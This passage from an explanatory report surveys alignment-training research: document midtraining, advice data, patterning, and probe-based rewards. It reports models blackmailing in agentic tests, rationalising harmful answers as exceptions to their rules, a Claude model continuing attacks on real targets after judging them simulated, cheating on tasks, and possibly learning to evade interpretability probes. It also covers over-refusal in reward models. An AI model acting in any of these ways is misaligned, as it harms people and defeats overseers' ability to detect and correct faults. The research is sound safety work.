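Developing solutions requires the most invention, and it is the step the procedure explains least. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets and call this repetition one of the most important parts of the work. Repeatedly choosing data by its results on the same three tests makes good scores on them less informative. The wider automated assessment partly offsets this problem, as long as the researchers don't also use it to choose the data.

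Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations, or why reinforcement learning improved a model's recall of the constitution without improving its answers to open-ended questions about it. This limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests fail to detect. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

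### What happened in other models

The advice data has the best support from outside Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Researchers wrote a list of good traits, had a stronger Gemini model generate situations that called for them, and trained on its revised answers. The model improved on all four held-out safety tests, including one based on agentic misalignment, with little loss of ability. Critique and rewriting seemed to be the most important stage, as at Anthropic, and the team recommends saving the most expensive model for it.

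Google DeepMind also found a side effect of an early dataset in which the model asked for clarification when a request was vague. There were so many of these examples that the model began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Nobody could have noticed the problem by reading the examples one at a time, because each was sensible.

OpenAI researchers found a similar benefit in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 per cent of the usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 independent tests, the new model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another run, the added conversations were all about health,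 but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and cheating at programming. These results support the claim that good conduct can spread from ordinary conversations to different situations, though the experiment didn't test whether training works better when it includes reasons.

The evidence on training with documents is more mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a companion study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight Qwen models on documents about a set of principles, and then on conversations that followed those principles. Agentic misalignment fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one of the models did about as well without the documents when it was trained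 on enough conversations that included written reasoning.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) had also found that training on documents about well-behaved AIs improved models' behaviour. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When such documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. But each question offered only two possible actions, and the models were too weak to test as agents.

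OpenAI then used the same collection of documents to train a model about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a benefit on two-choice questions but no consistent benefit in realistic conversations or agent tasks. The blackmail test was a partial exception, because the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs. On most of the other conversation tests, these two models scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on the subject of alignment at all may matter more than whether the AIs in the stories turn out good or bad. The experiment used different documents from Anthropic's and left out all other safety training, so it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's result, but it makes stories look less dependable as a remedy.

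A small amount of later training can also override the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had a model choose ships for trading voyages. They first trained it on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice was also the one the charter required. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced this to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it. The documents also did little to make models follow rules that the later examples never demonstrated.

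### Whether the reasons matter

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the reasons given for a preference can affect how a model generalises it. They trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first model's documents said that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the second's said that they were American. The researchers then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model favoured affordable art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

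Li and colleagues also compared bare safety rules with rules that came with explanations. Adding explanations improved behaviour, and so did adding more detailed rules. In one model, reasoning that twisted the rules to justify harm appeared in 20 per cent of cases after training on bare rules, 12 per cent with more detailed rules and 2 per cent with explanations.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found almost no such advantage. They trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on three versions of the same five rules. One version gave no reasons, another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third justified them by America's interests. The resulting models behaved much alike. This is a rather weak test of Anthropic's claim, since national interest is an odd reason for honesty and the researchers trained only one model on each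 version. But it shows that adding a reason to a rule doesn't always improve behaviour.

Later in the same experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for the opposite behaviour, answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of these requests, compared with 60 per cent for the models trained on the rules. After 120 steps there was little difference. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models trained on the rules had first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. Khursheed and colleagues point to a similar argument in a security incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after reasoning that they were simulated.

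Training on documents also failed to protect models that later learned to cheat. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on text that described cheating on tasks as acceptable, hoping that learning to cheat wouldn't then make them misbehave more widely. The models spoke favourably of cheating but still became broadly misaligned once they learned to do it. Inoculation prompting prevented the broader misalignment in the same setting.

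### Where the new training data came from

Anthropic learned from the failed blackmail test that safety training consisting almost entirely of conversations had not been enough to make a model safe as an agent. The proposed explanation, a gap in that training, suggested adding examples of agents resisting temptation. Anthropic tried this remedy first, and it was one of the least effective.

The best fix would have been hard to deduce from the explanation. If the problem was too much conversation and too little experience of acting with tools, adding more conversation seems like the wrong fix. The researchers arrived at the advice data after noticing that responses with better reasoning worked better, and they still had to think of moving the dilemma from the AI to the user. Anthropic had already suggested the broader idea of teaching principles, on philosophical grounds, when discussing Claude's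 constitution, and the experiments provided evidence for it.

Training on carefully rewritten advice is now a tested way to reduce this kind of misconduct. Google DeepMind's experiment extends the finding to another company's model, though with a somewhat different method. "Teach the reasons" is less specific guidance, because researchers still disagree about which reasons help and when. The results so far indicate that developers can't rely on documents or a trained character alone to make good conduct survive later training that rewards bad conduct.

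The relationship between the number of constitution documents and the blackmail rate is the closest thing to an invertible law. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Anthropic hasn't published a formula for the relationship, and the smaller collections differed from the larger ones in content as well as size. A builder could use such a formula to estimate how many documents to add, but not to decide what to write in them. Patterning attempts to calculate the content of the training data as well.

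## Patterning: working back from a wanted internal structure to training data

Interpretability researchers usually start with a trained model and try to work out what is happening inside it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead choose an internal structure and try to calculate what training data would produce it. Miller held that we can't deduce the cause from the effect we want, except with rare laws like the pendulum formula. Patterning is the most direct attempt so far to find such a law for the internal structure of a neural network, and it starts by expressing that structure as numbers.

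### Turning structure into numbers

Training ends with one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings would predict the data almost as well. The theory behind patterning covers all of them, giving each a probability that depends on its loss. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior:

p(w) ∝ π(w) e^(−nβL(w))

Here w is a setting of the weights, L(w) is its average loss, n is the number of training examples, and β controls how quickly the probability falls as the loss rises. The prior, π(w), is the probability of w before any data arrive. Suppose nβ is 100, and two settings with the same prior have losses of 0.50 and 0.52. The first is e^(100 × 0.02) = e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second.

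A structural coordinate is the average of some property over the posterior. Wang and Murfet measure a language model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They freeze all the weights outside one head, let that head's weights vary, and average the resulting rise in loss. The number reflects how much the head's weights can change before the model gets worse.

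Physicists use averages in a similar way. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulate a magnet as a 20-by-20 grid of tiny magnets that tend to line up with their neighbours. They put a wall down the middle with a small gap in it, chose one tiny magnet on the left, and measured how closely each half of the grid varied with it. At one temperature, the connection was more than 25 times as strong with the left half as with the right. Someone who couldn't see the wall could have worked out from this which side the chosen magnet was on.

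In a neural network, a susceptibility is the rate at which a structural coordinate changes as some kind of training example becomes more common. Retraining the model to measure each of these rates would take far too long. But researchers can estimate them all from small random variations of the model they already have:

χ = −Cov[f, ℓ − L]

In this formula, f is the measured property, ℓ is the loss on that kind of example and L is the average loss. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The formula has a minus sign because, if the variations that do unusually badly on repeated phrases also have high values of f, adding more repeated phrases to the training data would make those variations less probable and lower the average of f.

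Susceptibilities seem to pick up real structure. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used them to group tokens in a model with 14 million weights and found 510 groups that people could interpret. About half matched features that another interpretability method had found.

### The local learning coefficient

Another useful number is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights for a particular solution to work. Take all the nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss, and let V(ε) be their volume. Then

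λ = −lim log₂[V(ε/2)/V(ε)]

as ε shrinks to zero. This is the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the remaining error. If the model has a single weight w and its excess loss is w², the acceptable range of w is proportional to √ε. Halving ε divides the range by √2, so λ is ½. A second weight that matters in the same way would bring λ to 1, while a weight that makes no difference to the loss would add nothing.

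If two solutions A and B have the same loss, their odds under the posterior are roughly

P(A)/P(B) ≈ n^(λ(B) − λ(A))

If solution A's coefficient is ½ lower than B's, then with 10,000 examples A is about √10,000 = 100 times as probable as B. This suggests that when two solutions fit the training data equally well, a builder might favor one by changing the data to raise the other's coefficient.

### Reversing the measurement

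Suppose a builder makes small changes dh₁, dh₂ and so on to the amounts of several kinds of data. If the changes are small enough, their effects on a structural coordinate simply add up:

dμ₁ = χ₁₁dh₁ + χ₁₂dh₂ + …

Here χ₁₂ is the susceptibility of the first coordinate to the second kind of data. There is a similar line for every other coordinate, and together they make the matrix equation

dμ = χ dh

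apart from a constant factor, which Wang and Murfet leave out. This equation predicts the effect of a given change in the data. A builder who knows the effect dμ they want has to solve it for dh.

There are usually far more training examples than coordinates, so many different changes would have the same effect. Wang and Murfet take the smallest, meaning the one with the lowest sum of squares. It must have the form dh = χᵀc for some list of numbers c, because anything else in dh would add to its size without affecting the coordinates. Substituting this into the equation gives χχᵀc = dμ, and therefore

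dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ = χ†dμ

The matrix χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. It exists even when χχᵀ has no inverse, in which case it gives the smallest change that gets as close to the target as possible.

Take two structures and two kinds of data, with χ = diag(2, 0.5). This notation means that each structure responds only to its own kind of data:

dμ₁ = 2dh₁

dμ₂ = 0.5dh₂

To raise both coordinates by 1, the builder needs dh₁ = 0.5 and dh₂ = 2. The second structure responds a quarter as strongly as the first, so it needs a data change four times as large.

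Now suppose χ = diag(2, 0). The second structure doesn't respond to either kind of data, so no combination of them will move it. The pseudo-inverse is diag(0.5, 0), so a builder who wants to raise both coordinates by 1 gets dh = (0.5, 0), which raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

Real matrices are less tidy, because each kind of data affects several structures. But a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into independent pairs, each linking one pattern in the data to one combination of structures. A number called the singular value gives the strength of each link. Small changes to the kinds of data that the researchers measured can't reach a target that lies entirely outside these combinations, though a new kind of text might.

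Measurement error makes the formula unreliable for very weak links. If a link's true strength is zero but it is measured as 0.01, the formula gives a data change of 100 units, which would achieve nothing. Elliott and Murfet recommend replacing 1/σ, where σ is the strength, with σ/(σ² + c) for a small constant c. With c = 0.01, the useless change shrinks from 100 units to about 1, while the change for a link of strength 2 stays almost exactly 0.5.

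### Speeding up and preventing a circuit

If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later contains the word "Ada", the next word is quite likely to be "Lovelace". Many language models develop an induction circuit that makes this kind of prediction. At each word, one attention head records the word before it. A head in the next layer uses these records to find the word that followed "Ada" last time, and copies it.

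Wang and Murfet tried to control this circuit in a model with 3 million weights, two layers and 16 attention heads. Earlier research had found that one of the strongest pairs in the model's susceptibility matrix linked the circuit to repeated phrases in the text. According to the equation, changing how much those phrases count in training should therefore strengthen or weaken the circuit. The researchers multiplied the loss on the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each setting.

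The circuit barely formed when the tokens were ignored. Doubling or quadrupling their weight made it form sooner and more strongly. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with the highest weight often had three.

The intervention affected more than its target. Models that ignored the repeated phrases also responded somewhat differently to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The researchers compared the loss on ordinary text for only one run of each kind. The model with normal weights had the lowest loss, and the model without the circuit had the highest.

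This is good evidence that the equation correctly shows how to change the training data, but weaker evidence that the equation was needed. Someone who knew that the circuit copies repeated phrases could have guessed that a model which never learns from repeated phrases won't develop it. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the original model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, since the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure susceptibilities.

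The researchers also changed the data by hand, guessing at useful changes from a map of the model's susceptibilities instead of solving the equation. The original model organised runs of spaces by length, and this structure broke up when they replaced each run with a single space before training. When they stretched many closing curly brackets into long runs, the model developed a similar structure for brackets.

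### Choosing between two rules

The second experiment is more relevant to safety because it concerns models that look identical in training but differ afterwards. Small networks had to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correct or incorrect. In a correct string, such as "(()())", every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.

The training data contained only correct strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every answer right by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings such as "))((" distinguish the two rules, because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong. On a test made up of such strings, a network that checks nesting scores 1 and one that only counts scores 0.

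To favour nesting, Wang and Murfet wanted to lower the local learning coefficient of the nesting solution by a small amount ε and raise that of the counting solution by the same amount. The matrix χ has one row for each solution, and each entry is the effect of one training string on that solution's coefficient. If the two rows are uncorrelated and have the same sum of squares, a, then χχᵀ is just a times the identity matrix, and the pseudo-inverse gives

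dh = (ε/a)(χ(counting) − χ(nesting))

The builder should therefore add strings that raise the counting coefficient more than the nesting coefficient. Adding the opposite kind should favour counting.

The researchers measured 1,024 training strings, using three networks that had mostly learned nesting and three that had mostly learned counting. At one extreme were "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets, as in "(())))". The equation implied that adding these would favour counting. At the other extreme were "almost equal" strings, such as "))()", in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and closing brackets are mostly ahead. Adding these should have favoured nesting. Both rules give the right answer on all of these strings, so adding them doesn't indicate which rule to use.

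The researchers wrote programs to generate more strings of each type, replaced some of the original incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with the "almost nested" strings learned to count, as intended. The "almost equal" strings shifted the average towards nesting but left many networks counting. Wang and Murfet attribute this smaller effect to the original data, which already contained many more "almost equal" strings than "almost nested" ones.

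### Right result, wrong route

The researchers also checked whether the coefficients had changed as planned. They had with the "almost nested" strings, where the coefficient rose substantially for networks that used nesting and hardly moved for networks that counted.

The "almost equal" strings were meant to raise the coefficient for counting, but the coefficient fell for both kinds of network, and fell much further for those that used nesting. The strings had made nesting easier instead of making counting harder. The gap between the two solutions still moved in favour of nesting, as intended.

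Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for the equation, which assumes tiny changes. They had removed about two-thirds of the incorrect strings to make room for the new ones. The pendulum formula shows why the size of the change matters. Lengthening a one-metre pendulum by 2 per cent lengthens its period by about 1 per cent. But the period grows with the square root of the length, so adding two metres makes the period only 1.73 times as long, not twice as long as that ratio would predict. Doubling the period takes a total length of four metres.

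A straight-line estimate can even get the direction wrong. If a coordinate follows μ = h − h², increasing h from 0 to 0.1 raises μ by 0.09, close to the estimated 0.1. But increasing h from 0 to 2 lowers μ by 2, whereas the estimate is a rise of 2.

Another possible explanation is that the generated strings differed from the measured ones in ways that mattered. In this experiment, the researchers looked at extreme strings, described what those had in common, and generated more that fitted the description, rather than applying the calculated weights. For the "almost equal" type, the most extreme examples were correct strings with no obvious pattern, so the researchers used incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme.

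### From the posterior to ordinary training

The equation describes the posterior, a probability distribution over settings of the weights, but ordinary training follows the slope of the loss to a single setting. Wang and Murfet assume that training tends to find the solutions that the posterior makes most probable. They call this a hypothesis, cite some theoretical and experimental support for it, and regard their own results as further evidence.

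In the "almost equal" result, two steps that usually succeed or fail together had different outcomes. The researchers wrongly predicted how the data would change the coefficients. But given the coefficients they then measured, training moved as the posterior would suggest, towards the solution that had become relatively simpler. This supports the assumption, though only in tiny networks on an artificial task.

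Other researchers have avoided the assumption altogether. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) describes a method that calculates how each training example affects a chosen property of a model by working back through the actual training steps. A second model then learns to write text that produces the property. In one demonstration, the second model rephrased Wikipedia articles, and training on them left a QR code in the weights of the first model's last layer. The QR code is useless in itself, but it is a very exact internal target, and nobody could have guessed which articles would produce it.

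The method worked when the calculation used the Adam learning rule, but not when it used plain gradient descent, so the learning rule can affect which data lead to which weights. The posterior depends only on the loss, the data and the prior, so a calculation based on it leaves out the learning rule.

### A reward model with nine billion weights

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) extended patterning from toy problems to a practical one. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The researchers tried to reduce this bias in a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9 billion weights.

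They used a benchmark called RM-Bench, which asks a reward model to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. In the easy comparisons the right answer is longer or more formatted, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is the more elaborate. The researchers measured how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each kind of comparison. Their target was to raise the loss on the easy comparisons and lower it on the other two, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. They then gave each pair the weight

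ρ = 1 + α(χ†dμ)

where α sets the strength of the intervention. About 5 per cent of the weights came out negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the preferred answer with the rejected one.

A second version set separate targets for five types of question, such as mathematics and programming, which made 15 targets in all. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five training runs.

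| Test | Original model | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: right answer is more elaborate | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal: styles match | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard: wrong answer is more elaborate | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the model gained 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and lost almost exactly as much on the easy ones. It had become less biased but no better overall at recognising a right answer.

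This experiment also tested whether the calculation improves on the obvious guess, which is to give less weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is longer. Wang and colleagues tried weights of a similar scale that depended only on length. These overcorrected, so the model did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, and they lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than the calculated weights did.

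The calculation also had a bad side effect on RM-Bench questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response is to answer these questions, but the model's accuracy on the easy comparisons fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent.

Each weight belongs to one training pair, so the researchers could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model not to refuse unnecessarily, but patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting these weights to 1 reduced the fall in accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on the hard comparisons. The version with 15 targets avoided most of the damage without this correction, though it did worse on RewardBench 2.

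The calculated weights also worked on other models. Training Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters on the same reweighted data raised their accuracy on the hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points. A builder could therefore measure susceptibilities on one model and use the results on a larger one, much as μP lets builders tune the learning rate on a small network. But the gain was only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, so builders may need to repeat the measurement for each new family.

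### How much the theory contributed

The targets in the larger experiment were losses on a benchmark, which measure the model's outputs, whereas those in the first paper were an attention circuit and the complexity of two internal solutions. Nobody has yet shown that patterning can produce a chosen internal structure in a model of this size, which is the use of patterning most relevant here.

The intervention was also far stronger than the theory covers. At the chosen setting, the equation required the average loss on the hard comparisons to fall by about 2, but a reward model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss can't go below zero. Wang and colleagues say that the theory supplies only the direction of the change, and that they found by experiment that it is useful at this strength. They chose the strength and the three-part target by trying several.

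The researchers took their targets from RM-Bench and also used it to measure the result. RewardBench 2 was more independent, but they had consulted it when choosing their settings, so they had no fully held-out test.

Methods that need less computation may work just as well. SteerRM reduces the same bias without retraining, by suppressing certain internal features while the reward model runs. Its best published gain on the hard comparisons was 13.2 points, on a different model. For patterning, measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computation on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target needs another training run.

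### Between a hint and an invertible law

For very small changes, dh = χ†dμ is a fully invertible law, and the same matrix also shows which targets are out of reach. None of the experiments kept to changes that small. In the reward model, researchers calculated thousands of useful weights that nobody would have guessed, but they had to find the right strength by trial. The equation was much more than a hint there, but it fell short of an invertible law because it gave the direction of the change and not its size.

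The bracket experiment belongs lower on the scale. The measurements drew attention to certain strings, and people turned that hint into a recipe by describing those strings and generating more of them. Adding "almost nested" strings is now a tested way to get a network that counts, while adding "almost equal" strings makes nesting more common but doesn't guarantee it.

For safety, the hardest part is choosing the target. Wang and Murfet suggest that a builder might one day require that "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data", but they accept that specifying good structures is difficult and that the link between their measurements and safe behaviour needs more study. The bracket experiment also needed networks that already used each rule, so that the researchers could measure the susceptibilities inside them. Nobody has an honest model and a deceptive one known to differ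 only in honesty, so a builder who wants honesty can't yet write down the dμ needed to calculate the data.

Wang and Murfet eventually want to measure a model repeatedly and adjust its training data as it learns, so that each change is small enough for the equation to hold. That would bring patterning close to intentional design, in which researchers use interpretability to steer a model during training.

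## Using interpretability to steer training or to check the result

A developer could use a probe that detects false statements either to check a trained model or to steer its training. To check the model, the developer would run the probe while the model answers questions, and delay the release if the model often states things that the probe classifies as false. To steer training, the developer would reward the model for answers that the probe classifies as true.

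It is risky to use the same probe to steer training and to check the result. A model trained to score well on a probe will probably do so whether or not it has become more honest, much as Claude did well on the blackmail test after training on similar scenarios. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed keeping interpretability as a check. The start-up Goodfire wants to use it to steer training as well.

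### Choosing what a text teaches

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, compares training a model to buying an extremely expensive lottery ticket. Developers alternate between training and testing, then have to hope that their tests cover everything they care about. Scaling laws help predict the overall loss, but developers can't steer training during a run. McGrath wants training to work more like a thermostat, with developers measuring the model during the run and adjusting in response, which he calls intentional design.

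His main example is a text in which a model does simple maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would make the model better at maths and also teach it to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can label. For each feature it then calculates a score:

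s = average over tokens of f(t) × [d · g(t)]

Here f(t) is how active the feature is at token t, and d is the direction that represents the feature in the model's activity. The gradient g(t) measures how changes in the model's activity would affect the loss. A score far from zero means that training on this text would change the feature substantially. In McGrath's example, the text affected features for pirate speech, but it also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with maths.

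Suppose a user complains, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate". A developer could find the features that match the complaint and try to keep the maths without them. The obvious method is to delete the pirate part of every update, but McGrath reports that this eventually fails. Training on the texts still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to produce it. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam argue that developers should not fight backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the gradient. They should instead change the training so that it doesn't push the model to learn the unwanted habit, as preventative steering does by supplying the habit from outside.

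McGrath accepts that the pirate problem has easier solutions, such as generating the same maths in ordinary English. He is more interested in habits nobody has noticed. He says suitable algorithms for selecting lessons exist, but mentions only related methods that inspired them, including patterning.

### Taking a trait out of the reward

Several of McGrath's colleagues later worked out what it means not to fight the training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually reward a model for good answers and penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The best possible model under that arrangement gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability

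π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model can answer a maths question correctly in plain English or in pirate speech, and originally chooses pirate speech 10 per cent of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. If raters prefer pirate speech, so that those answers earn 3 extra points of reward, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20. The model then uses pirate speech 69 per cent of the time.

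A developer with a probe for pirate speech can subtract its score s from the reward:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − λs(x,y)

The share of pirate answers stays at 10 per cent if the subtraction removes all 3 points, but rises to 23 per cent if it removes only 2. The correction therefore depends on how well the probe measures the trait and on choosing the right strength λ.

Bhalla and colleagues show that inoculation prompting, steering and data filtering can have the same effect as this subtraction. In each case, the developer accounts for the trait in some other way, so training is less likely to build it into the model. The derivation assumes that the rewarded traits are statistically independent, which may not be true in practice.

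Researchers tested the four methods by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5 per cent of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. One trait, a habit of mentioning goblins, then appeared in about half of the model's answers, including those on unrelated subjects. All four methods could reduce the planted traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable when a trait was spread through the whole answer.

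### Reading the data before training

Developers don't normally know which traits their data will teach. Bhalla and colleagues ran a set of preferred and rejected answers through a model before training on them, and looked for features that were more active in one group than the other. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, these differences predicted which behaviours would become more or less common after training, and accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the model learned (R² of 0.9).

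Most of the work used Dolci, a collection of about 260,000 pairs of answers published by the research institute Ai2. Training on Dolci improved models' general abilities but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as fiction. Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. Correcting for these pairs preserved the gains in ability without the loss of safety. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar result on an earlier Ai2 model, in which researchers used probes to find the responsible examples, removed them and retrained the model.

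The method also found a group of stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Training made the model enthusiastic about writing these stories, which few developers would think to test for.

Some problems were harder to fix than to find. After training on Dolci, the model gave users many more web links on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented. It also flattered people who sent it nonsensical theories of physics. Goodfire's interventions only partly reduced the invented links and didn't fully remove the flattery.

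### A probe as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's best-known experiment, which used a probe to supply the reward for training Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Checking each claim with a strong model and a web search is slow and expensive. Earlier research had found that a model's internal activity can track whether a claim is true even when its output doesn't reliably indicate this, which suggested that a probe might check claims more cheaply.

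They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or unsupported. They used the labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate the probability that each was false. When that probability was high, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct the claim in a separate conversation. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made Gemma more likely to produce ones that scored well.

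The reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each retraction or correction. Because this copy was separate, the model in training could raise its score only by writing something different, not by changing its own internal activity alone.

The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from fixing or retracting claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

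This makes the result less impressive as an example of shaping what a model learns. When Prasad and colleagues left the corrections out of the text, the reduction was 31 per cent. The original Gemma achieved a similar reduction without reinforcement learning when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections. Training helped, but much of the benefit came from monitoring the model and interrupting it.

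The monitoring also caught only 56 per cent of the trained model's false claims. Gemma corrected 22 per cent of the claims caught and retracted 36 per cent, so it corrected or retracted about a third of all its false claims.

The probes compared well with the alternatives. Using them to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. In a test without reinforcement learning, Gemma wrote 256 possible responses to each doubtful claim. Using the probes to choose among these responses had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade them.

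Prasad and colleagues also looked for side effects. A model can avoid false claims by saying less, but the trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6). In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers 50.9 per cent of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within a point of the original's, but the score on MMLU, the exam questions used to test Chinchilla, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

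Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a tool called Silico, which it advertises in *Build AI models the way you write software* as the first platform for "intentional model design". In *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and said it had used interpretability and reinforcement learning to halve a model's hallucinations. That summary is generous, because the trained model on its own improved by only 10 per cent.

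### The objection to training on a detector

The best-known critic of this kind of training is the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who calls it "The Most Forbidden Technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on the method they use to find out how the model produced it. Otherwise, he writes, "you are training the AI to obfuscate its thinking". Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument in 2022.

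Every detector misses some faults, so training a model to score well on one rewards both removing the fault and having a fault the detector misses. Afterwards, the developer can't use that detector to tell which happened. This problem can arise even if the model has no intent to deceive.

McGrath replies that this happens with naive methods but that fairly simple changes can prevent it. In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's internal activity as on the original's. But Prasad and colleagues measured this in a single training run, and they caution that the model might learn to get around the probes under stronger training.

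Byrnes thinks Mowshowitz is right about the straightforward version of this training for language models, but not about every version. His counterexample is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must turn a belief into a reward. Yet people don't usually stop believing that their friends suffer. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what people want without directly changing the beliefs it depends on. He later added that even this arrangement could reinforce a way round the detector if one turned up by chance.

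Goodfire's frozen copy provides some of the same separation, but choosing among the lessons in a text, as in the pirate example, may not. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a forum discussion of McGrath's essay, one participant argues that selecting lessons this way would escape the objection only if developers could correctly interpret every part of the update, because otherwise the pressure moves to the parts they don't understand.

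Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should study these methods anyway. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and developers already accept this when they train on outputs. He sees no reason in principle why training on internal activity must be different. He also expects the risk to depend on the purpose. If a model can do well in training without the fault, a detector only has to make the fault score worse than the alternative. The detector has to withstand much more optimization pressure if the task rewards the fault.

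Developers who train a model only on its outputs can still check its internals afterwards, but if they also train on the internals, they need another way to check the result. This weakens the comparison with training on outputs.

### Evidence on what happens to the probe

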